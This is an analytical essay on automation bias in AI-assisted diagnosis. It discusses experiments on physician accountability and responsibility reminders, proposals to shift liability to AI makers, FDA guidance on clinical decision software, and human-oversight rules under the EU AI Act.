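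Later findings are mixed. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students on a simulated task of identifying enemies in combat. A less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not held accountable. Lerner (2003) reviewed research on accountability and concluded that it can reduce bias, have no effect or make bias worse. The evidence on AI fits that conclusion. Being accountable for accuracy gave students a reason to check the automated advice, but a radiologist who expects to answer to a jury that trusts AI has a reason to agree with the AI, even when checking suggests that it is wrong.

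### Doctors told that they are fully responsible

Liu and Wu's recent *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* nearly repeats Skitka's experiment, this time with clinicians. In it, 96 physicians in four groups diagnosed ten vignettes adapted from the Chinese medical licensing exam. For each vignette, they gave their own diagnosis, then saw GPT-5.2's advice and reasons, and could change their diagnosis if the advice differed.

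A control group received no special statement about responsibility. The second group was told that physicians bore full responsibility, and the third that physicians and the AI's developers shared it equally. The fourth group saw reminders of responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed, which Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility.

| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
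|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | |
| Full | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to 9.8) |
| Equal | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to 0.7) |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | +12.5 (4.3 to 20.7) |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference. Liu and Wu take this as evidence that liability pressure alone may not overcome automation bias. But physicians in the control group probably already assumed they were responsible, as doctors normally are, so the comparison may only show that a reminder has little effect. The interval is also compatible with a benefit or loss of almost ten points.

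The gain from dynamic responsibility is more promising, but it may not reflect greater resistance to wrong advice. Physicians in that group agreed with the AI and changed their answers more often than the control group did, so they could have improved mainly by accepting correct advice. Greater willingness to change can't fully explain the gain, because the equal-responsibility group changed its answers about as often and finished 22 points lower. The dynamic group may have been better at choosing when to change, or some of the gap may be due to chance, since each group had only 24 physicians. Liu and Wu do not separate cases where GPT-5.2 was right from cases where it was wrong, so they report neither an adoption rate nor a resistance rate.

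The physicians also faced no real legal consequences. A reminder on a screen may work because it prompts a doctor to look again, rather than because it changes who would be liable for a mistake. If so, hospitals could use such reminders without waiting for a change in the law. Liu and Wu warn that doctors may start to ignore the reminders over time.

### Moving liability to the makers

In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for laws that would shift much of the liability away from doctors. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the policy would protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation. It would also make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable when a defective product harms a patient. According to Bettelheim, the AMA wants to hold hospitals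 and others responsible for harmful errors made by products they require doctors to use, and wants AI companies to carry insurance and disclose how well their products perform.

Protecting doctors who reject AI advice would address the penalty that mock jurors imposed, but unconditional protection would also cover a doctor who dismissed a correct warning without looking at the scan. A narrower rule could protect doctors who recorded a sensible clinical reason for disagreeing. Anderson already advises doctors to document what they did when they choose not to follow an AI's recommendation. Such notes would also help investigators tell careless rejections from reasonable ones.

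The case for shifting liability to AI makers is strongest for errors that doctors can't detect. Bettelheim gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor cannot verify. Holding the doctor liable for such an error would not prevent the next one, whereas the maker could change the software. The case is weaker when the patient's record plainly contradicts the AI's advice, because the doctor is then best placed to catch the mistake.

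AI makers may be hard to sue. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that opaque software makes it hard to establish what caused an error. Phillips explains that in England and Wales, software on its own generally falls outside the Consumer Protection Act, which makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. European legislators have been extending product liability to AI, and the Law Commission plans to review the law in England and Wales.

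The public also consistently considers physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, according to Johns Hopkins researchers cited by Bettelheim. The researchers argued that this happens because the doctor appears to control the technology. But doctors have much less control than they appear to when they must use a tool, have a few seconds for each alert and can't inspect the tool's reasoning.

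### The FDA's test of independent review

Regulators try to prevent injuries, and they rely heavily on clinicians as a safeguard. Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets certain conditions. It must not analyse medical images, and it must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. A tool that reads mammograms therefore has to meet the FDA's device rules, while one that suggests diagnoses from written notes may not have to.

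The FDA published guidance on these conditions in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. It recommends that makers explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses and how it arrives at its advice. The 2022 version generally treated software that gave one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. The revised version is more permissive when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA regulates products, not medical practice, so the guidance does not require clinicians to do the review it relies on.

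Relaxing the preference for lists may do little harm, since Spitzer's radiologists accepted wrong advice more often when it headed a list. The larger problem is the assumption that clinicians will notice bad advice if they can review the basis for it. Clinicians often missed bad advice when they had Jabbour's heat maps or Chanda's cited sources, though Pesapane's radiologists did better with heat maps of images they were trained to judge. The evidence therefore supports relying on clinicians' review only for some tools and users, and the FDA's test does not require makers to measure whether that review works for their own tools and users.

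The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled medical devices need a new regulatory framework, according to Bettelheim. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor their systems' performance. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, wants the agency to keep its current approaches for generative AI and not to add monitoring that isn't based on a product's actual risk. Monitoring that counted only malfunctions would repeat the main weakness of MAUDE. To detect cases where a clinician accepted a wrong diagnosis from the AI, a hospital would need to keep the AI's advice and, where possible, the clinician's answer before and after seeing it.

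### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, which include most diagnostic software that needs outside approval as a medical device. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse it, and remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

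The EU AI Act as adopted would apply its high-risk rules to medical devices from August 2027. In late 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying those rules and loosening how they apply to such devices.

Clinicians must be able to ignore the AI, but this ability is not enough. Participants in almost all the experiments described so far were free to reject the AI's advice, and many still accepted errors. Evidence that awareness helps is also limited, since the studies of AI training described earlier did not show that training protects clinicians from wrong advice.

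Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* warns that human oversight can become "procedural theater", in which a person is formally responsible but relies on the machine in practice. Officers in the Kenyan clinics showed some ability to tell unsafe alerts from safe ones, which suggests that this is not inevitable, but they caught only some of the errors.

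Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a manufacturer could test whether it is before selling a tool. Clinicians similar to the intended users could read a set of cases, including some that the tool had actually got wrong, first without its advice and then with it. A comparison group would read the same cases twice without the advice. The results would show how often clinicians caught the tool's errors and how much correct advice they rejected. A hospital could repeat the test with its own staff after a year of use, when they might trust the tool more than the clinicians in the manufacturer's study did.
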